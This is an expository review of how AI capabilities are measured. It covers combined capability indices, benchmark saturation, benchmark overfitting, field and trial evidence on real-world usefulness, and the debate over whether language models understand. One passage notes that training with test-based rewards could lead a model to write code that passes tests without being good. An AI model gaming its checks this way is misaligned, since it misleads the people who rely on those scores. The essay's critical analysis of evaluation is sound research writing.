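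Estimates at the top of the scale are also the least certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a very hard test and an extremely hard one produce almost the same data. The first model to do well on such a test may get too high an ability estimate until other results correct it. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds data, so older scores can change slightly, as when o1's score later became 142.7.

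A single number also can't show how models differ in their strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It estimates four abilities instead of one. Four abilities describe the differences better but require more data on each model, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that coverage of smaller models is already patchy.

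### Adding model size and measurement error

Kearns argues that two common ways of estimating abilities each leave something out. Factor analysis ignores scaling, the tendency of larger models to do better, so what it identifies as an ability may instead reflect model size. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, account for scale but extract abilities using principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but has no separate error term. As a result, a quirk in one benchmark's wording can distort the estimated abilities.

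Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. With n for the number of parameters in a language model, it can be written in two steps:

ability k = wₖ · log n + a part that size doesn't explain

log-odds of success on task i = weighted sum of the abilities + error specific to task i

The weights wₖ set how strongly each ability depends on size. The calculation first corrects the scores for guessing. Kearns fitted this to 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems.

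Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for language model size, and that the general ability Ilić and Gignac reported probably was too.

The thesis's own comparisons don't fully support this. Kearns also fitted a version that used log-odds but left out model size, and its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. So it seems that switching from raw scores to log-odds broke up the dominant factor, and that adding size changed little. In a simpler check, removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of what the tasks have in common but leaves a good deal unexplained.

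Kearns next tested whether the abilities could predict results on an unseen task. Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the left-out task to learn how the abilities related to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
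|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least 12 tasks by chance about 36% of the time. A single task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the difference between the two averages. The abstract reports higher predictive accuracy but mentions none of this. The unseen tasks came from the same collection and had the same multiple-choice format, so they are a mild test of generalisation. The clearer result is that both methods predicted much better than size alone.

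### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks can also disagree because models differ in how much they have trained on the test task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove these differences by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's own training set before testing it on that benchmark. They used 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

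They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0, on average, for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a random pair of models in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ranked a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, on average, instead of 76%. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including the two mathematics benchmarks, where it went from 0.55 to 0.84.

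The dominant factor, here the first principal component, accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that one underlying quality largely determines what a model can achieve after fine-tuning. If so, much of the apparent variety in models' strengths comes from what their developers had prepared them for.

Some of the improvement may come simply from fine-tuning raising small models' scores above chance. Small models that haven't learned a test's format score near chance, so their order is mostly noise. Raising their scores would make rankings agree better even if all the models had started with the same preparation. The sample also runs from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold range that favours a strong first component both before and after fine-tuning.

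The main objection is that this method measures a model's potential, whereas most people use models as released. If one assistant answers medical questions well today and another would do so only after more training, a patient should prefer the first. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend using their method alongside ordinary testing. The method suits a company choosing a model to adapt. It is less practical for comparing leading commercial models, since some developers don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them and many newer benchmarks have no training set.

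### When the best models tie

A combined index needs benchmarks on which the best models still get different scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when evaluators can't reliably distinguish its top models and those models are near the highest score anyone has observed. They measured this for 60 benchmarks using the gap between the first and fifth models:

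R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²)

A value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues class values of at least 0.7 as high or very high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks had values in that range.

The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep huge test sets from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the first and fifth models score 95% and 93% on 1,000 questions. With √n, the standard error is 6 points and the saturation value is 0.89. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points and the value is 0.03. Switching between the two methods left only 18% of benchmarks in the same category, although their order changed little. The count of saturated benchmarks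 is therefore much less secure than the finding that some are more saturated than others.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The effect of test size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that privacy doesn't help.

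### Estimating ability from solved problems

Two models may solve the same problem differently, one directly and the other after several mistakes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences can reveal ability once scores no longer do. To recreate saturation with past models, the researchers called a question saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They collected only correct solutions to those questions from newer models. From these solutions, they tried to predict each newer model's ability on the harder questions, as measured by an item response model.

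In the best method, a language model compared pairs of solutions, one from a newer model and one from an older model of known ability. Its squared error, averaged over 16 newer models, was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

The baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of models from the previous six months, although new models are usually better. A fairer baseline would add the typical six-month gain, which might remove some of the method's advantage.

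The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. It underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2 to 3 units when comparing them with the models of late 2024. With a equal to 1, an error of 2.5 units means predicting 50% for a model that would score 92%. This is a serious weakness for evaluators who want early warning of a sudden advance. Hiding the models' written reasoning also made predictions worse in three of the four subjects, and developers of commercial models often don't release that reasoning. Even so, in coding the method beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested without their written reasoning.

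### Training toward many benchmarks at once

Combining scores protects against a developer training a model toward one benchmark, because that score stands out from the others, but it offers little protection if the developer trains toward all of them. Suppose a model has an ability of 1, and training toward ten benchmarks raises its log-odds of success by 1 on each. Its scores now fit an ability of 2 perfectly. No benchmark stands out, so neither item response theory nor factor analysis can detect the change. On a task of difficulty 1 that the model was not trained for, the estimate predicts a score of 73%, but the model gets 50%.

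There is good evidence that training on test-like material can raise several scores together. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison, giving older and newer models the same training of this kind almost removed the newer models' lead on both MMLU and GSM8K. An index built from those two benchmarks would have recorded that lead as greater ability. If developers everywhere train on more test-like material each year, this could also explain part of the rise in an index such as the ECI.

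Practice is unlikely to explain the whole common factor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the first component grew stronger when every model had the same preparation, and it rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well each predicted web pages and research papers from 2025, written after the models' release. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ = 0.78). Practising test questions can't raise a model's score on text that doesn't exist yet, so the factor must partly reflect something broader learned in pretraining.

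For models tuned to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51. Instruction tuning also makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so this doesn't show that their benchmark scores were inflated. The best evidence for a real common factor therefore comes from base models with at most 14 billion parameters, while concern about inflated scores centres on large, heavily tuned commercial models.

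One could test this directly by training copies of one model on practice material for different numbers of benchmarks, then comparing the rise in the index with the change in performance on tasks that resemble none of the benchmarks in the index. Finding such tasks takes some care, because benchmarks overlap in what they cover. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find 314 concepts that a model represents internally but that a set of ten common benchmarks never touches. These include legal concepts and concepts related to how an assistant handles its own instructions and the limits of role-play. Some of them may not matter to users, but a developer could raise all ten scores without improving the model's handling of any of them.

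## How test scores compare with results in real work

A model that solves 60% of a set of software problems won't necessarily do 60% of a programmer's work, though people usually want a benchmark score to show how useful a model will be. Even a good score on fresh, private questions doesn't show how much of the work the model can do. Neither does a combined ability index, because researchers build it from the same kinds of test.

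Researchers check test scores against results in real work in three main ways: by asking experts to judge a model's output, by measuring what changes in workplaces that adopt AI tools, and by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model. Expert review is the weakest evidence about usefulness, because the experts judge the output outside the work it was meant for. Workplace studies measure real work, but people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. Random assignment removes that difference, although a small trial can still be less informative than a large workplace study.

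### Code that passes tests but not review

SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests, but in a real open-source project the maintainers also read each proposed change, or patch, before they merge it. METR (2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

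Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 of the original patches written by people, without telling them which patches these were. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

The average acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps imply approximately these averages:

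| Patches | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Original human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

METR reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the problem. METR also tried a looser standard, counting any patch that a maintainer rated as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. The gap was similar, so the maintainers were not just objecting to trivial faults.

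The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's margins of error leave out, so a model with a raw rate of 34% could reasonably have an adjusted rate anywhere from 45% to 56%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse. But METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally require, and this favoured the models.

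METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one of the problems. But it didn't choose the patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. If more of the failed patches were acceptable, the true gap is smaller.

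The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study shows that a test score is a poor estimate of how many patches a project could use without changes.

### Research questions that have no answer key

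Experts can also grade work that no program can score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because the papers weren't public, the agent could not have learned their findings in training or found them online.

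The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering.

The original authors rejected both results, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agent had proposed sensible hypotheses, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agent mostly added caveats to its claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

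This study lacks two of METR's safeguards. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they didn't grade comparable human papers under the same conditions. They had also answered the questions themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach. But both reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and the agent's own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision.

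The sample is also only two attempts. Both failed, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 78%. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw similar failures, which makes a fault in the original set-up less likely. They plan further tests with newer models. Their results are good evidence that skill at research engineering doesn't guarantee good judgement about what to investigate, but we can't estimate from them how often current agents would succeed.

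### More code in one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' output before and after they started using AI. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers can review.

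Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. But this rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if adopters' output rises by 60% and their colleagues' by 10%, the estimate is that AI multiplies output by 1.6/1.1, or about 1.45.

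The researchers' main estimate was that developers who adopted AI produced 1.46 times the output expected without it. This assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. The two groups had similar trends before adoption, but a developer might start using AI at the same time as taking on more work. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. They are more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the increase.

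The company had also made the number of pull requests a target, so developers had a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. They could not measure how valuable the added code was.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure wouldn't reveal code that will be hard to maintain in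 a few years.

He and colleagues treat the company as a favourable case because it enthusiastically promoted AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. Their estimates are therefore closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### Why more activity doesn't mean as much finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several stages of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work unattended.

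| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions of software that developers publish, rose by only 30%. This may be partly because lines of code and commits are poor measures of work, since an AI tool can write many more lines than a person would for the same function.

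Demirer and colleagues put the difference down mainly to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare a release, and extra code is of limited use until they do. They describe each stage with a formula in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. If the two have equal weight, a single stage looks like this:

output = [½ · x^(−3) + ½ · h^(−3)]^(−1/3)

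Here x is the amount of code, h is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the paper's estimated elasticity of substitution. If x rises to 2.8 and h stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. This example assumes equal weights, and the paper's full model has several such stages in a row.

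Even a released app may have no users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied since mid-2025, but no rise in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data are not enough to tell which.

This study is also observational, so someone might adopt a tool just before a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, and that adopting coding tools without AI didn't produce the same effects. Most of their evidence comes from public code, so it may not apply to software that companies build for their own use.

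### Trials with experienced developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took about 20% longer when AI was allowed. Leading models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own at the time, so a good benchmark score did not bring the expected benefit in this trial.

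That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the original trial (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for newly recruited developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero effect.

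The follow-up probably understated the benefit because, as METR explains, some developers declined to take part or held back certain tasks. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid having to do them without it, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the people and tasks in the trial. METR now considers the follow-up's data an unreliable measure of the speed-up and is changing the study's design.

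### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on digital biology tests to over 17%, from about 5% for novices with only ordinary internet access.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that together represent most of a demanding virology procedure. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

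Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. On the easiest task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference was just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the study's five tasks estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures. The results fit a modest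 benefit better than no benefit, but they are uncertain.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials when participants asked for help with cloning. A novice may not recognise such an error or know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people can learn things from watching someone handle cells that they can't learn from text. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and they warn that results could differ with newer models or more skilled users.

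### Separating the reasons for a gap

A high score may bring only a small benefit at work for at least five reasons: the test may be narrow, the model may lack context, people may be a bottleneck, the organisation may be slow to change how it works, or the model may have overfitted the benchmark. Only overfitting is a failure to generalise from benchmark training to new problems, so a disappointing result at work doesn't by itself show that the model overfitted.

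The maintainers in METR's study rejected patches for faults that the automatic tests didn't measure, which is the clearest evidence that the test is narrow. This gap between passing the tests and being accepted could exist even if no model had trained on anything like SWE-bench. Memorising the original fix would, if anything, make a model's patch more likely to be accepted, since the maintainers' projects had already merged that fix.

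Lack of context is harder to isolate. A maintainer knows a project's unwritten conventions and plans, while the model sees only the code and a description of the problem. In a study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not significant. Older code may depend more on unwritten knowledge, but the newer code also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference.

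The benefit can be limited when people have too little time to review a model's output, as in He and colleagues' company, or too little knowledge to use it, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. When slow adoption is the limit, the benefit should grow with practice. He and colleagues estimated that AI raised output to 1.51 times its normal level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. But better models appeared over the same period, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of experience.

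To find out how much each reason matters, researchers need to change one thing at a time. Here are some invented results for a single model:

| How researchers assess the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Published problems, automatic tests | 70% |
| New problems of equal difficulty, automatic tests | 65% |
| The same new problems, maintainer review | 42% |
| The same again, with project guidelines and one round of comments | 55% |

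Only the 5-point fall on new problems suggests overfitting. The further 23-point fall reflects the stricter standard of review, and better context and feedback recover 13 of those points. None of the rows shows whether a team would finish more software, which also depends on how much time its reviewers have and how well the team has adapted to the tool.

The distinction is less clear if a developer trains a model with RLVR, using automatic tests as the reward. The model could learn to write code that passes tests but is less readable, which would count as overfitting to the scoring method. METR's study can't show whether this happened, because it didn't include versions of the same models from before that training.

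### When benchmarks understate a model

A benchmark can also make a model look less useful than it is. Some of SWE-bench's tests reject correct solutions that would satisfy a user who needs the problem fixed. OpenAI says these tests are so strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

Most benchmarks also give a single model one attempt, but a user can try again or switch to another model. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much scores on 16 benchmarks would improve if the user could choose the best of 21 models for each question. The average score was 82.4% with the best single model for each benchmark and 88.8% with the best model for each question. They report that errors fell by an average of 54%, or 82% if the user could also choose among repeated attempts.

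Those percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. A rise from 98.8% to 99.5% on one benchmark counts as a 57% reduction in errors, although it affects fewer than one question in a hundred. The rise in the average score from 82.4% to 88.8% removes only 36% of the errors. More importantly, the results are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because the calculation assumes that the user always knows which model to choose or which answer is right, without extra effort or expense. A programmer with thorough tests can come close to this, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't.

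People can also contribute knowledge or judgement that a model lacks. In the digital biology tests, novices working with models often matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models working alone. The harness also affects performance, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A benchmark that tests a model alone, or without the tools its users have, can therefore underestimate what they achieve with it.

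## Whether tuned models understand or recombine human text

Neither a test score nor a result at work shows how a model arrived at its answers. Critics often say that language models only rearrange what people have written, while others credit them with understanding. "Understanding" is too vague to test as it stands, but the dispute contains three narrower claims that researchers can test:

- Copying: a model reproduces passages from its training data.
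- Recombination: a model joins facts and procedures from its training data in new arrangements.
- Abstraction: a model has formed concepts or rules that work in cases unlike those it learned from.

All three can be true of the same model. For example, it might recite a famous poem from memory and also solve an arithmetic problem that was not in its training data.

### What each claim predicts

There are about 80 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers, and no training set could contain the sum of every pair. A model that only copied would therefore fail on most of them. A model that recombined what it had learned could add any pair by applying single-digit sums and the carrying rule digit by digit. A model with an abstract grasp of place value could also add in base 9, where carrying starts at nine instead of ten.

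| Claim | Where the model should succeed | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Questions in its training data | The same questions with new details |
| Recombination | New questions that familiar steps can solve | Questions that need a step without precedent |
| Abstraction | Unfamiliar settings where the same rule applies | Few places that depend only on wording or setting |

The line between recombination and abstraction isn't sharp. Even to apply a procedure to new numbers, a model must separate the procedure from its training examples. The dispute is therefore partly about how general a model's procedures are. Tests of this with altered rules, such as addition in base 9, gave mixed results for models from 2023.

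### Whether text alone can carry meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding is recovering that intention from the form. Text provides only the form, and they argue that no amount of it is enough for a model to learn how form relates to speakers' intentions.

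Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, but has never seen the things they write about. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in place of the other. It can keep up small talk, but when its correspondent describes an attacking bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't work out a useful reply because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

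Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) also take this view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mainly about the costs and harms of large models. They describe a language model as a system that uses probabilities to stitch together sequences of words from its training data, without reference to meaning. They argue that readers supply the meaning, because people are used to fluent text having an author who meant something by it.

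Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the definition, arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. A person can know what an aunt is by knowing how aunts relate to parents, sisters and children, and text contains much information about such relations. On this view, a model could have part of what people mean by understanding without any contact with the objects its words refer to.

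Another reply is that text contains more than bare form. A statement that two expressions are equal, for example, restricts what both can mean. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* that such statements are enough for a learner to reproduce the meaning relations of some simple artificial languages. The proof does not hold for languages in which an expression's meaning depends on its context, as it does in English, so the result gives some support to both sides.

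A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice about the bear. This would count against Bender and Koller's practical prediction that such a system would be useless in an emergency, but not against their claim about meaning. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas the chatbot could assemble an answer from the many accounts of bears, sticks and weapons in its training data.

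The argument also applies less directly to tuned models than to base models. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that add something to form, such as reading tests that link questions to their answers. Tuning uses data of that kind. In RLVR on programming problems, for example, the reward depends on what the model's program does when it runs. The model is therefore no longer learning from form alone, although this connection to the world outside text is narrow and doesn't teach it about physical things such as bears.

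### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), sets aside meaning and asks how well a system learns. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with. In a much simplified form, his measure averages this quantity over many tasks:

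(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If one system masters a new game after ten rounds and another needs a million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, even if they end up playing equally well.

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test on this principle. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a tuned model can learn the rules of unfamiliar games. But the denominator of the fraction for such a model includes trillions of tokens of text and an undisclosed amount of tuning on similar tasks, so nobody outside the developer can calculate it.

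### Matching answers to training text

The claim that models copy text is the easiest to check. Researchers can count how many n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) in a model's output never appear in its training data. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) found that, for short sequences, text from the models they tested was less novel than text written by people. For longer sequences it was at least as novel, although GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) found almost the reverse in Pythia, a different family of models. For sequences of more than four tokens, the models' text was less novel than human text, and larger models were less novel than small ones.

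Both studies show that copying cannot explain everything the models wrote, since much of it appeared nowhere in their training data. However, new text is easy to produce. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, millions of times more than any training set contains, so a program that chose words at random would produce almost entirely new sequences.

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu et al., 2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which is meant to measure something closer to originality. Lu and colleagues use a search algorithm to measure how much of a text could be reconstructed from snippets that occur on the web, either word for word or nearly so. Suppose that in a 100-word paragraph, 60 words fall inside matching snippets of at least five words and 20 fall inside matches of at least ten. The paragraph is then 40% unique at length five and 80% unique at length ten. The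 index adds up these percentages over a range of lengths.

Professional authors scored 66.2% higher on the index, on average, than language models. Lu and colleagues also found that alignment, their term for tuning toward human preferences, lowered models' scores by an average of 30.1%. By this measure, preference tuning makes a model's wording more like existing text, which fits the evidence that raters favour familiar phrasing. It doesn't follow that tuned models copy more ideas, because an old argument in new words would score well and a new theorem in standard mathematical language would score badly.

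In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to find where answers come from when their wording doesn't match the training text. An influence function estimates how the probability of a particular answer would change if one document had counted for more in training. They applied the method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens.

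For factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, many of the influential documents showed how to do that type of calculation, in formulas or code. These documents usually did not contain the answer or the intermediate results, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with the others.

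This is good evidence that models handle the two kinds of question differently. They seem to retrieve factual answers but use a general procedure for mathematical ones. However, the procedures were simple and common in the training data, so the result is consistent with either recombination or a modest form of abstraction. The method is also approximate, and the sample covered only a small part of the training data.

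### Board positions inside a network

Researchers can also look for abstractions inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on games of Othello, each written as a list of the squares played, in order. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, even when the researchers left about a quarter of all possible games out of its training data.

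They then trained probes, small programs designed to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes identified which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. A probe might find information the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to represent a different position. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the altered position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the network represents squares as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white, which makes the board much easier to read from the network's activity.

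These experiments are strong evidence that predicting a sequence can lead a network to represent the situation behind the sequence. Researchers still dispute how general that representation is. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an analysis on LessWrong, found that the network computes the board largely through many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares and patterns, rather than through one general rule for the game. Enough narrow rules can give the right answer almost everywhere without amounting to the simple rule a person would state. Othello is also a favourable case because it has only 64 squares and exact rules.

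### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). If a model has learned the law behind its data, it should use that law when it learns a related task. Their inductive bias probe repeatedly trains a model on small artificial datasets that are consistent with the law, then checks whether its predictions for the missing cases also follow the law.

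In their main example, they trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have done this easily. Instead, the formulas that best described its force predictions did not resemble Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. In Othello, networks tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, as if they had learned only what they needed about the board to predict the next move.

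The orbit experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model has learned the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned nothing general. Planets follow ellipses, and someone can extend an ellipse accurately without knowing about forces, as Kepler did before Newton. The network may have learned a regularity like Kepler's because its training required nothing more. The result also depends on how the researchers trained the network further, since a different procedure might have revealed knowledge that theirs missed.

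These networks also differ greatly from a tuned chatbot, which has been trained on physics textbooks and can write down Newton's law. It is harder to determine whether a chatbot uses a law than whether it can state it.

### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, tests whether models can apply the concepts they explain correctly. People who can explain a concept can usually apply it too, so a few exam questions are enough to test their understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the same exam is unreliable for a model whose misunderstandings follow a different pattern from people's, because the model could pass without having the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

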